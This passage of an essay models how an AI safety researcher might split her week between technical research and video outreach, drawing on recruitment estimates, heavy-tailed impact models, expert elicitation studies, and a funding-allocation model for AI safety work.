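| The recruit does ten years of research, discounted by 20% a year | 4.5 |
| The recruit starts three years from now | 2.3 |
| The recruit is half as productive as Ruth | 1.1 |
| There is an even chance that the recruit would have come anyway | 0.56 |
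| There is an even chance that someone equally good would have filled the post | 0.28 |

With a discount for time, the recruit is worth about a sixteenth as much as the ten years of research Ruth could do herself. Ten hours a week on the video series for a year would take her about 500 hours, or a quarter of a research year. If her part in the series brought in one such person, that would slightly more than make up for the research she gave up, but not if she then spent another 200 hours training the recruit. Without the discount, the recruit would be worth 1.25 years of research, which would easily make up for the time spent on both the series and the training.

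The value of recruits' work also varies widely. If it is log-normal with σ = 2, the median recruit's work is worth only 14% of the mean. A programme that recruits hundreds of people can hope to get roughly the mean value per recruit. Someone who recruits one or two people will usually get much less, though one of those recruits could achieve far more than the recruiter would have.

The available data are most informative about whether people stay in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports preliminary results from over 600 profiles of people who had completed one of nine fellowships. About 80% were still working in AI safety, but this does not show how many would have done so without a fellowship. About a fifth of the fellows had also taken part in another fellowship, so more than one programme could count the same person as a success.

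There is even less evidence on replacement. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that when someone gets a job after a programme, the field grows only if they would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Some programmes have asked participants whether they would have got there anyway, but none of those it audited had published anything on who else would have filled the role, which would mean asking employers. An extra applicant adds little where organisations already turn away many people similar to those they hire, which a commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* suggested is the case at organisations receiving 300 to 500 applications for each position.

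Experienced people are harder to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a shortage of people with deep knowledge of the field and of senior staff to run organisations. This shortage makes an experienced recruit more valuable than the table indicates, but it also means Ruth gives up more by mentoring, because she is one of the people in short supply.

### Dividing the credit equally

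Estimates of the value of a whole career can go wrong in a similar way. An online spreadsheet for valuing careers in AI safety used an assumed 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster, in scenarios where their work was plausibly important, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gave the average value of a researcher instead of the marginal value. A field of 500 people probably has more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000.

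The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort reduces the risk by a similar amount. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of success, the average researcher contributes 0.01 percentage points. If the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000, added two points, one more researcher would add

2 × log₂(1001/1000) ≈ 0.003 points,

which is less than a third of the average. The spreadsheet's maker added a correction for this. The marginal value could also be higher than the average if a project needs a minimum number of people and is one short.

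The spreadsheet's main conclusion was that a career in AI safety seems tremendously valuable unless someone holds an unusual set of confident beliefs, mostly because the estimate included the vast number of people who might live in the future. But preventing extinction saves the same future whether research or outreach achieves it, so a bigger future makes both of Ruth's options more valuable without changing which is better.

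### Asking experts to compare

Experts may find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to put a number on either. In March 2022, Sempere asked six researchers how many times more valuable one work was than another (*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, 2022). The 15 works ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours making comparisons, and an app combined the answers into a scale.

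The researchers ranked the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about how much their values differed. One researcher judged the most valuable work to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while another put the ratio at about four trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). A commenter defended differences this large by comparing a short wiki entry with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered a problem 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, the gap would be 11 orders of magnitude. This estimate multiplies the three factors as if they were independent, so modest errors in each could change the result a great deal.

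The researchers also contradicted themselves. One compared four works in sequence, and his answers implied that the best was 400 times as valuable as the worst. When he compared those two directly, he said it was 33 times as valuable. For another pair of works, the two methods gave ratios of 10 and 50,000. Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined opinion as a standard for judging new projects, but these results made him more sceptical of it.

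Sempere (2022) tried again with nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, he asked six researchers for ranges instead of single numbers. Most of them used two methods. One was the earlier app, and the other compared each grant with a reference grant, then the reference grants with a year of one well-known researcher's work. The ranges that the same person gave for the same grant often did not overlap, although each was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

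After an hour of discussion, the estimates were much closer together, and for a typical grant all the ranges overlapped. But ranges can overlap and still differ widely. For a grant to study the global politics of AI at Oxford, one person's range was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anyone's, and two others gave 48 to 90 and −16 to 54, which overlap only between 48 and 54. Sempere considers the convergence weak evidence of accuracy, because people may have shared useful facts or just given in to social pressure.

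Many of the researchers thought one grant accounted for most of the value, and most considered several grants nearly worthless. Before the discussion, one researcher gave the Oxford grant 71% of the total. These estimates fit the idea that impact is heavy-tailed, but they show only that the researchers believe it, since nobody knows the true values.

For important decisions, Sempere prefers to break an organisation's effect into steps and estimate each one. He tried this for the Oxford group, now called GovAI. He assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it if so, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that this would go well. Multiplying the three probabilities by the 5-point rise gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. He reported 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied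 by the initial 50%.

He then replaced the numbers with ranges and got 0.52 points. The averages of those ranges multiply to only about 0.06, so this result seems roughly ten times too high. Mistakes like these are easy to make, but readers can easily find them when every step is written down, whereas they can't check an expert's feeling that one grant is worth 71% of the total. The five-point improvement remains the largest uncertainty. Sempere based it mainly on the group's founder having taken a senior post at DeepMind, and thought it could reasonably be below half a point.

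Later work has improved the statistics. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* examines how to turn a set of such answers into values. Better statistics can average out random inconsistency, but if the judges all overrate research because they are researchers, the average value for research will be too high.

### Viewer minutes and research years

Ruth could estimate her outreach in quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) and her research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). To compare them, she would need to know how many viewer minutes are worth one research year, which nobody has measured.

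Suppose she is three times as able as the average machine learning researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Ten hours of her research are then worth 10/2,000 × 3 × 10 = 0.15 QARYs. Suppose ten hours of her help would add 20,000 QAVM to the video series. The better choice then depends on the exchange rate between QARYs and QAVM.

| Viewer minutes worth one QARY | Value of ten hours of outreach | Value of ten hours of research | Better choice |
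|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 QARYs | 0.15 QARYs | Outreach, by a factor of 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Outreach, slightly |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 0.15 | Research, by a factor of 7.5 |
| 10 million | 0.002 | 0.15 | Research, by a factor of 75 |

The two are equal at about 133,000 minutes. Ruth could derive a rate from what the same money buys, but the result depends on which comparison she chooses. At Abramovitch's estimate of 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar for a good channel, a million dollars buys 150 to 300 million QAVM. The same amount buys 170 QARYs from the excellent scientist, which gives roughly 1 to 2 million minutes per QARY. Using the conference social event instead gives 5,000 to 10,000 minutes per QARY. Both rates compare only production costs, and two things that cost the same may not be equally valuable.

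*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports answers from 50 blog readers with experience in AI alignment, who estimated the value of various things relative to one additional graduate of a training programme for technical researchers. Their median answers imply that one good maker of explanatory videos is worth about two such graduates, and that a journalist covering AI is worth slightly more than one. Individual answers varied widely and several questions were ambiguous, so it recommends using the results only as a very rough starting point. One commenter thought the respondents had massively undervalued changes in US government policy, which might account for much of the benefit of outreach.

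Averaging over the possible exchange rates doesn't solve the problem either, because the same beliefs can lead to opposite conclusions in different units. Suppose Ruth thinks a QARY is equally likely to be worth 10,000 or 1 million viewer minutes. In QARYs, her outreach is worth either 2 or 0.02, which averages 1.01, far more than the 0.15 from her research. In viewer minutes, her research is worth either 1,500 or 150,000, which averages about 76,000, far more than the 20,000 from her outreach.

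The average in QARYs would be right if she knew how much good a research year does and was unsure only about how much good a viewer minute does, while the average in minutes would be right if she knew the value of a minute. She knows neither, so she would have to estimate both in terms of something she ultimately cares about, such as the chance of preventing a catastrophe. She could ask new safety researchers what brought them into the field to estimate how many viewer minutes it takes to recruit one, but that would leave out any effect on voters and governments.

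Comparisons within one kind of work are easier. *Relative value functions* proposes storing the estimated ratio between each pair of options, because a single unit works badly when options have little in common and hides how their values are related. If two videos have similar audiences and messages, Ruth may be fairly confident that one is worth three times as much as the other, even if she has no idea what either is worth in research years. So she can choose between two videos, or between two research projects, without knowing the exchange rate between videos and research.

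## How should one researcher divide the working week?

Ruth cannot calculate the best use of her ten hours without knowing how many viewer minutes are worth a year of research. But she can work out how the answer changes with that number, and with things she knows more about, such as how much an interruption delays her work and what her contract allows her to say.

### What the next hour adds

Suppose Ruth's total impact is the good her research does plus the good her outreach does. She should then move hours from one to the other as long as the hour she adds does more good than the hour she takes away. If she ends up doing some of both, the next hour would do the same amount of good in either.

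For example, suppose that r hours of research and o hours of outreach a week are together worth

3√r + √o.

Research is three times as valuable as the same amount of outreach, but each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. After r hours of research, the next hour adds about 3/(2√r), and after o hours of outreach, the next hour adds about 1/(2√o). Ruth gets the most value when these are equal, which happens when r is nine times o, so she should split 40 hours into 36 of research and 4 of outreach.

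Now suppose that returns are constant, with every hour of research worth 3 and every hour of outreach worth 1. The next hour of research is always worth more than an hour of outreach, so she should spend all 40 hours on research.

| Hours of research and outreach | Value with square-root returns | Value with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 19.0 | 120 |
| 36 and 4 | 20.0 | 112 |
| 30 and 10 | 19.6 | 100 |
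| 20 and 20 | 17.9 | 80 |

With square-root returns, giving the video channel its ten hours is only 2% worse than the best split, and it is better than refusing. With constant returns, it reduces Ruth's impact by 17%. So whether her returns diminish matters much more than whether she gives the channel four hours or six.

Square-root returns are a strong assumption for research, because they imply that half a week's work produces 71% of a full week's results. An experiment may produce nothing until the researcher has spent weeks setting it up. Diminishing returns are more plausible for outreach, where she can correct the script first and leave the less useful hours of filming to others. A few well-chosen hours of outreach are therefore easier to justify than ten.

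Other people's work affects how much an hour of each activity is worth, but it does little to make Ruth's tenth hour less valuable than her first. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that additional effort now does more good through advocacy than through research. If that were true of Ruth's work, the 3 and the 1 might need to be swapped. However, its argument is about AI governance, and its author admits to having "skin in this game".

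None of this depends on how skewed the results are. When impacts add together, an hour is worth its expected impact, whether that comes from steady small results or a tiny chance of a huge one.

### When only the best result counts

Skew matters in a different way if safety depends on one excellent test and Ruth's other papers add nothing. Her research is then worth only as much as her best attempt, and more hours help by giving her more attempts.

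Suppose that results follow a power law, and count the smallest possible result as 1. The chance that an attempt exceeds x is then x^(−β), where β is one less than the exponent α used for power laws earlier. The best of n attempts will typically be near the level that one attempt in n exceeds. At that level x^(−β) = 1/n, so

x = n^(1/β).

Newman finds that the average size of the largest of n draws grows at this same rate when n is large. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) gives the same result for investors in start-ups. The result holds only when β is above 1, because otherwise the mean is infinite.

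If Ruth gives up a fifth of her attempts, the expected value of her best attempt falls to 0.8^(1/β) of what it was. The table also shows the loss if ten hours of outreach a week reduced her attempts by a quarter.

| β | Share of the top 1% of results | Loss from 20% fewer attempts | Loss from 25% fewer attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 17% | 21% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 9% |

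Ruth loses more by doing research part-time when the tail is heavier. If β is 3, later attempts rarely beat her best so far by much, so she loses little by skipping some of them. But if β is 1.2, any attempt might far exceed everything she has done before.

The same reasoning applies to outreach. When β is 2, n^(1/β) is the square root of n, so the earlier split of 36 hours for research and 4 for outreach is right if only her best paper and her best video count. If β is 3 for both, and research is still three times as valuable, she should spend about six and a half hours on outreach. If β is 1.2, she should spend about three minutes on it. If outreach were three times as valuable instead, she should spend about three minutes on research. Heavy tails in both activities are therefore a reason to specialise, but not a reason to choose one activity over the other.

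The table compares Ruth only with herself, but other people are also trying to build the test that everyone adopts. Suppose 600 equally able researchers make 20 attempts each, and only the best of the 12,000 results matters. Ruth has a 1 in 600 chance of producing it. If she makes only 16 attempts, her chance falls to about 1 in 750, a loss of 20% however heavy the tail is. Her returns in a crowded area are therefore close to constant. The smaller losses in the table apply only if she is nearly alone in working on her problem.

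The formula also treats attempts as independent and equally promising. The finding that a physicist's most-cited paper could be any of their papers gives this some support. In the model fitted to those physicists, cutting the number of papers from 20 to 16 lowers the typical citations of the best one by about 9%, close to the loss when β is 2. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) compared real careers with randomly reshuffled ones and found an exception. In the years around tenure, faculty members' most-cited papers did not fall at random, although those of scientists in its comparison samples did. The hot streaks that Liu and colleagues found also depart from independence. If Ruth can drop her weakest ideas first, she will lose less than the formula implies.

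### Should heavy tails encourage gambling?

Ben Pace draws a bolder conclusion from heavy tails. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Ngo's account of their debate, Pace argues that small groups can have much more extreme effects now than before the industrial revolution. He concludes that people should put significant effort into high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously. He doesn't think AI policy is a good place to find such successes.

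If impact adds up, a risky plan is no better than a safe one with the same expected impact. But as one commenter on the debate pointed out, risk can help when falling just short of a threshold is as bad as achieving nothing. Suppose a safe plan always produces 8 units of impact, while a gamble has a 20% chance of producing 25 and otherwise produces nothing. If avoiding a catastrophe takes 10 units, only the gamble can succeed. If it takes 6, the safe plan always works and the gamble usually fails. The commenter suggested that Pace might think the world is below the threshold, while Ngo thinks it is above.

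This would matter to someone in charge of the whole field's effort. Ruth's work is a small part of the total, and nobody knows where the threshold is, so each unit she adds raises the chance of crossing it by roughly the same amount. She should still choose the option with the higher expected value.

Ngo replied that a high-impact goal doesn't require a high-variance strategy. A start-up with a crazy idea should probably still join Y Combinator and follow the standard advice. Ruth can likewise study an unusual problem in careful papers and reach the public through an experienced video team. Ngo also disagreed about policy, because he thinks a single law can be an extreme success. Governments drove the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet. If he is right, heavy tails are no reason to prefer research to work that influences governments.

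Pace acknowledged that his argument depends on the rare, very large outcomes being mostly good. He thinks they are, because most projects achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal. A commenter disagreed, citing OpenAI and the environmental groups that blocked genetically engineered crops as possible examples of harm. Ruth should worry more about doing harm when she speaks in public than when she tests a model, because a failed test mostly wastes her own time, while a reckless statement could damage her colleagues' reputations as well as her own.

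Another argument from heavy tails is that newcomers should start with the path that would be most valuable if they turned out to be very good at it, because they can't know whether they will be until they try. One essay used this argument to urge most people early in their careers in effective altruism to try technical safety research for a few months, even if they had only a small chance of excelling. Its author later abandoned that conclusion because governance had come to seem more tractable and alignment research less so. He now recommends governance work to most of these people, except those who have outstanding research talent or are very well suited to something else. He still defends much of the reasoning, which can support either path depending on which seems more valuable.

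In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used the heavy-tailed distribution of researchers' value to argue for leaving technical research. They suggested that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who delays dangerous AI gives the best researchers more time to work, and that time could be worth far more than the median researcher's own results.

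If Ruth is an average researcher in a field of 600 technical researchers, a year of outreach would have to delay dangerous AI by about 15 hours to give the field as much research time as she gave up. Ten hours a week for a year would have to delay it by just under four hours. But it is hard to know whether a video series would delay AI at all. A commenter called Linch noted that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI, so one person's effort might naively have 100 times more effect in alignment. That comparison assumes that slowing AI means offsetting developers one by one, but an alarming test result could delay a whole company.

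Larsen and colleagues include such tests in what they call buying time, along with papers that make the arguments for AI risk more concrete. Much of the outreach they recommend targets AI companies and machine learning researchers. Ruth may therefore already be doing the work they favour, and their argument gives her little reason to move to public videos. Oliver Habryka thought buying time might be the best use of his own time, but he feared that their advice would make the world worse if many people followed it. He thought campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate, and that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it.

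These arguments depend on different amounts of foresight. The best-of-n calculation requires none, since it works even if the result of every attempt is pure luck. The advice to try research assumes that people differ in lasting ways that a trial can reveal, but nobody has to see those differences beforehand. Pace's advice works only if people can recognise promising gambles in advance, and he thinks talented people often can. The argument for buying time works only if researchers can tell, before they leave research, whether they are among the exceptional few.

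*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) suggests that scientific success could be completely random, because scientists tend to copy citations to authors who already have many. This copying can keep some authors ahead even if they are no more talented. The model explains only citations, but if research value worked the same way, the best-of-n calculation would still hold and the advice based on talent would not.

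### Personal fit

80,000 Hours argues that in a field where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, it could be worth changing paths for a small improvement in relative fit, because going from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output. Among the physicists, though, career citations at the 90th percentile are only about 1.5 times those at the 80th, and citations at the 95th are about twice those at the 80th. The claim would hold for a log-normal distribution with σ = 2, where the ratios are 2.4 and 5. Ruth's expected gain would be smaller than any of these ratios because she can't be sure which percentile she would reach.

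Small differences in ability can still matter a lot when one failure ruins the whole result. Suppose a project has ten steps. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right has a 35% chance of completing the project, while someone with a 95% chance on each step has a 60% chance. Ruth's tests may be like this, since a single flaw in the design can make the results meaningless.

She also has to compare her strengths with other people's. If she is three times as good as a colleague at research and twice as good at helping with videos, the colleague should help the channel, because the same amount of outreach then takes away less research. Larsen and colleagues think technical research especially needs people who can generate new ideas and tolerate long periods of confusion, while buying time needs people who communicate well and use feedback to improve their work. Ruth probably knows which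 description fits her better, even if she can't estimate her percentile.

### Research makes outreach more valuable

So far the two kinds of work have been separate, but viewers may listen to Ruth partly because she does research. Suppose every hour of research is worth 3, and an hour of outreach is worth one tenth of the number of hours she spends on research that week. Her total is then

3r + (r × o)/10.

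When she spends all 40 hours on research, an hour of outreach is worth 4, so it seems to be worth more than an hour of research. But each hour she moves from research to outreach also makes her other outreach hours less valuable, and if she gave up research completely, her outreach would be worth nothing. Her best split is 35 hours of research and 5 of outreach, for a total of 122.5. With ten hours of outreach, the total falls back to 120, the same as with none.

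A reputation takes years to build and lasts longer than a week. An established scientist could probably spend a year on outreach without losing much credibility, while a beginner has little credibility to draw on. So it may make sense to do more research early in a career and more outreach later, even if the best split for a week considered on its own is the same at every stage.

Some research also helps Ruth's credibility more than other research. Transformer argues that slow academic institutions such as peer review and formal credentials earn scientists much public trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of that trust when they built their own system. A peer-reviewed paper might therefore help her outreach more than a forum post with the same result, though it would take longer to write.

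Giving opinions on unrelated topics can reduce a researcher's credibility. *You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer* imagines an expert called Steve who posts something "Anti-Worm" and later needs help from "Pro-Worm" politicians. The AI industry can point to the old post to dismiss his warnings, and can use it against his colleagues too. A similar mistake by Ruth would also hurt her colleagues, so she should be more cautious than her own interests require.

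### Does outreach take time from research?

The French survey by Jensen and colleagues might seem to show that outreach takes no time away from research. Researchers who popularised science published 2.38 papers a year, compared with an average of 2.28. About 20% were active in popularisation, industry and teaching, compared with the 14% expected if the three were unrelated. If each activity left much less time for the others, the share should have been below 14%.

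But these researchers did far less outreach than the channel wants from Ruth. Over three years, about half reported none, and only 4% reported ten or more actions, such as a public lecture or a newspaper interview. Ten hours of outreach every week will not fit into a researcher's spare time the way an occasional lecture might.

Bao, Calice and colleagues surveyed 5,208 scientists at American universities for *Are Productive Scientists More Willing to Engage With the Public?* and found that the more productive ones were slightly more willing to take part in public scholarship. Being willing takes no time, so this is even weaker evidence about how outreach would affect Ruth's research.

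Some academics have had worse experiences. In Times Higher Education's *Public engagement means 'sacrificing' academic career*, respondents typically said that engagement had harmed their research careers because promotion depended almost entirely on research. One manager said that colleagues thought engagement should happen only outside contracted hours. The French averages could hide this kind of harm, though these reports don't show how common it is. If Ruth depends on grants or promotion, she should ask how her funder or department would treat a year with fewer papers and a successful video series.

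Ten hours of outreach can also take more than ten hours away from research. Suppose Ruth needs half an hour to get back into her work after every interruption. If the channel calls her ten times for an hour each, she loses 15 hours of research, compared with 11 if she does the same outreach in two five-hour blocks. The half hour is invented, but she could measure her own figure by keeping a log for a few weeks. She could also offer the channel a full month between projects instead of ten hours every week.

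### What an employer allows

A researcher at an AI company may not be free to do the most useful outreach. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, some staff at Google DeepMind in Britain found in autumn 2026 that their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged.

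British law overrides such clauses when a worker makes a protected disclosure, for example by revealing a crime or a danger to health and safety. A general argument that Google is developing AI too fast might not qualify. Even an unenforceable clause can discourage people from speaking. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* thought its purpose would be "to basically intimidate people".

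If Ruth is considering a job at a company, she should read this part of the contract before signing, because it may still restrict what she can say after she leaves. A restriction on criticising one company could still leave her free to explain AI risk in general, but it would do more to limit outreach about that company's own models, where her inside knowledge would be most valuable.

Staff can also use their influence without appearing in a video. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that more of them should object loudly inside their companies, and sometimes resign and speak publicly. He thinks this works partly because companies fear losing people they need. If he is right, a researcher who is hard to replace may achieve more with an hour of internal argument than with an hour of filming, but only while the company wants to keep her.

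### A three-month trial

Ruth could give the channel ten hours a week for three months and then decide whether to continue. A trial can be worthwhile even if she expects outreach to be slightly worse than research, because she would continue only if it went well.

Suppose a researcher is planning the next two years, and ten hours a week of research are worth 10 units of impact a month. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she would be excellent at outreach, in which case the same hours would be worth 40 units a month; otherwise they would be worth 2. The expected value of outreach is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6 units a month, slightly less than that of research, so without a trial she should stay in research.

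Three months of outreach would produce an expected 1.2 fewer units than three months of research. The benefit depends on how much she learns from the trial. Suppose it has a 30% chance of clear success if she is excellent and a 5% chance if she isn't. After a success, the chance that she is excellent rises to 60% and outreach is worth an expected 24.8 units a month, so she should continue. Without a success, the chance falls only to about 16% and outreach is worth an expected 7.9 units a month, so she should return to research.

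| What the trial reveals | Expected total over two years |
|---|---|
| No trial, research only | 240 |
| Nothing | 239 |
| The weak evidence described above | 270 |
| Exactly how good she is | 365 |

Even weak evidence raises the expected total by about 12%, although she has only a one in ten chance of seeing a success. If she is excellent, the trial will still fail to show it 70% of the time. The gain would mostly disappear if the interruptions reduced her research by another 25 units, or if little time remained.

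The same calculation supports advising newcomers to try technical research, provided that a trial can show whether they are good at it. Larsen and colleagues think that 6 to 12 months is often enough to tell whether someone has a reasonable chance of being exceptional. They also say that the top 10 to 20% of junior researchers are relatively easy to identify, but that it is extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% will be exceptional. Many people could therefore learn from a trial that they should stop, but those who continue still wouldn't know whether they will be among the few whose research matters most.

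View counts would be a poor test for Ruth, since only one or two videos may come out in three months. She would learn more from weekly feedback. The scriptwriters could record how many of her corrections changed the script, and a few test viewers could try to explain the argument back to her. She could use this feedback to judge whether she is good at the work, but not whether the work makes AI safer.

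Ruth also has to choose whom to address. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications* reports searching for a rigorous comparison of audiences and finding none, and says that many such decisions are "currently made on instinct". She could address two audiences during the trial, but three months would give her little evidence about each.

Before she starts, she should decide what result would persuade her to continue. After three months she will know and probably like the people making the videos, and that will make it harder to judge the results fairly.

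## How should a whole field divide its effort?

Even if the AI safety field should put a tenth of its effort into outreach, Ruth need not put in a tenth of hers. Ninety full-time researchers and ten full-time communicators put the same hours into each job as 100 people who each spend four hours of a 40-hour week on outreach and the rest on research. The specialists will probably achieve more, because they get more practice and don't have to switch between jobs. If each of the 100 generalists loses three hours a week to switching, the field loses 300 hours a week, the work of seven and a half people.

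### Specialists in a mixed field

Even if Ruth's own returns hardly diminish over a week, the field's returns can diminish quickly, because the 600th researcher may find that others have taken the best problems. The field should keep moving people into outreach until the next person would do as much good in research as in outreach. Most people, though, should do only one or the other.

The field could rank its members by how good they are at outreach relative to research, then move people into outreach from the top of the list until it had enough communicators. If each person's returns to an activity don't diminish as they spend more time on it, only the person at the cut-off has a reason to split the week between the two.

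This reasoning works less well for outreach that needs an active researcher's knowledge or reputation. A full-time communicator can film and edit a video but may not notice that the script misdescribes an experiment. It may therefore be better for specialists to do most of the outreach and for many researchers to contribute a few hours a month.

Too many researchers may switch to outreach even when the argument for switching is correct. Suppose the next person to switch would do more good in outreach than in research until ten of the field's 600 technical researchers have switched. Each of the 600 could correctly conclude that the next switch would do good, but if they all switched at once, there would be no technical researchers left. They can avoid this by switching a few at a time and keeping track of how many have already done so.

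Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thinks the field has overshot in roughly this way. SURA, the position he opposes, stands for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". He distinguishes two plans. The first is a global pause on AI development, which needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty. If no such pause happens, the second plan is for the leading companies that care about alignment to stop just short of superintelligence and spend whatever lead they have on alignment research. This needs sympathetic companies with good alignment teams.

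A field can prepare for both plans at once, which one person can hardly do. Until about 2023, according to Alexander, most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely and prepared for the second plan. After ChatGPT they rightly put more effort into the first, but he thinks many now treat the second as discredited. McAleese's 2025 figures included nearly eight technical researchers for every advocate, which doesn't suggest a shortage of technical work. But Alexander objects mainly to proposals that would weaken the second plan, such as asking concerned employees to leave AI companies.

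In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated a similar division of money and effort. They exchanged statements privately and revised them until both were content to publish. They convinced each other on many points, so some of the field's disagreement might also shrink if more people argued it through.

### A model of research and influence

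*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with general human-level abilities) goes well. The paper focuses on how fast the funder should spend the money, but the funder also has to divide it between research and influence.

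The stock of research includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. The stock of influence is how much control the field has over how AI develops, whether through personal connections or laws. Influence in this sense is much broader than public outreach. A large investment that gives a funder a say in an AI company counts as spending on influence. A popular video would add to the stock only if it led to some control over what developers do.

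Each stock grows with spending and fades with time:

dR/dt = x_R^η_R × R^α_R + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c(t) + λ_I × I

R and I are the stocks of research and influence, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on them each year. The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish, α sets whether an existing stock makes further growth cheaper, and a negative λ makes the stock fade. The factor c(t) falls as more groups compete for influence over AI. Cook chose these values:

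| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent, η | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Extra growth from doubling the spending | 23% | 15% |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rate of fading, λ | −0.03 a year | −0.25 a year |
| Half-life | 23 years | 2.8 years |

Returns diminish steeply for both research and influence. Spending ten times as much only doubles the growth of research and raises the growth of influence by 58%. Influence also fades much faster than research, because the companies or officials the field has influenced may stop mattering. Cook guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

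The two stocks combine into preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how well research and influence can substitute for each other. With equal weights, a field with 4 units of research and 1 of influence has the same average as one with 2.5 of each, but the first field may be much less prepared.

| ρ | Preparedness with 4 and 1 | Preparedness with 2.5 and 2.5 |
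|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 (Cook's guess) | 2.15 | 2.5 |
| Close to 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| −10 (very poor substitutes) | 1.07 | 2.5 |

If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, where S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l sets its steepness. (The published page omits the "1 /" here. It also subtracts the last term of the influence equation, which would make influence grow by itself when λ is negative.) In the medium-difficulty scenario, l is 0.1 and Q is 10% if AGI arrives immediately. The next unit of preparedness then adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 2.5 at even odds. The funder maximises the average of Q over all the years in which AGI might arrive, discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes and anything else that might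 make the work useless.

With these guesses, the funder should divide its money roughly equally between research and influence during the 2020s. This held on average whether Cook and Corlouer assumed that making AGI safe would be easy, medium or hard, and whether they put its median arrival date in 2030, 2040 or 2050. After 2030, spending on influence fell faster than spending on research, probably because the price of influence was rising.

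The result depends heavily on how well research and influence can substitute for each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, because it is cheaper and lasts longer. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder has to buy influence quickly, because in the model the field starts with much more research than influence, even after adjusting for their importance.

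### How much the equal split depends on guesses

Users can set around 40 inputs in the model. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" on each of his guesses, "sometimes no more", and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. Cook and Corlouer urged readers to enter their own numbers.

A simplified version shows how much the exponents matter. If the funder spends all its money in one year, gives research and influence equal weight and sets ρ close to 0, the best share for research is η_R / (η_R + η_I). With exponents of 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, that share is 60%. But Cook's 90% ranges were 0.1 to 0.6 for research and 0.1 to 0.5 for influence, and across those ranges the best share for research varies from 17% to 86%.

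The amount of money was uncertain too. Cook counted $32.3 billion within effective altruism and assumed that about $4 billion would go to AI risk. More than half of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Halving the starting money lowers the funder's expected success in the model by about 31%.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treated research the funder doesn't pay for. If universities and AI companies would produce plenty of safety research anyway, the funder's own research adds less, and the case for influence is stronger.

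A more important omission for outreach is that the model gives the funder no way to delay AGI. Many advocates want to reach the public because they hope for a delay. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wants to tell the public what harm unchecked AI development could do, and thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the US government could easily stop the race if this were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the machines they need come from a handful of factories. Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, so on this view outreach needs to make people care more rather than change their minds.

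Delaying AGI could be very valuable under the model's assumptions. With a returns exponent of 0.3, if the field spent 10% more on research for a year, research would grow only 2.9% faster. A delay of about 11 days would produce as much extra research, provided that the field kept working at its usual rate. So if spending the same money on outreach could delay AGI by more than 11 days, outreach would be the better use of it, even before counting any other influence it had.

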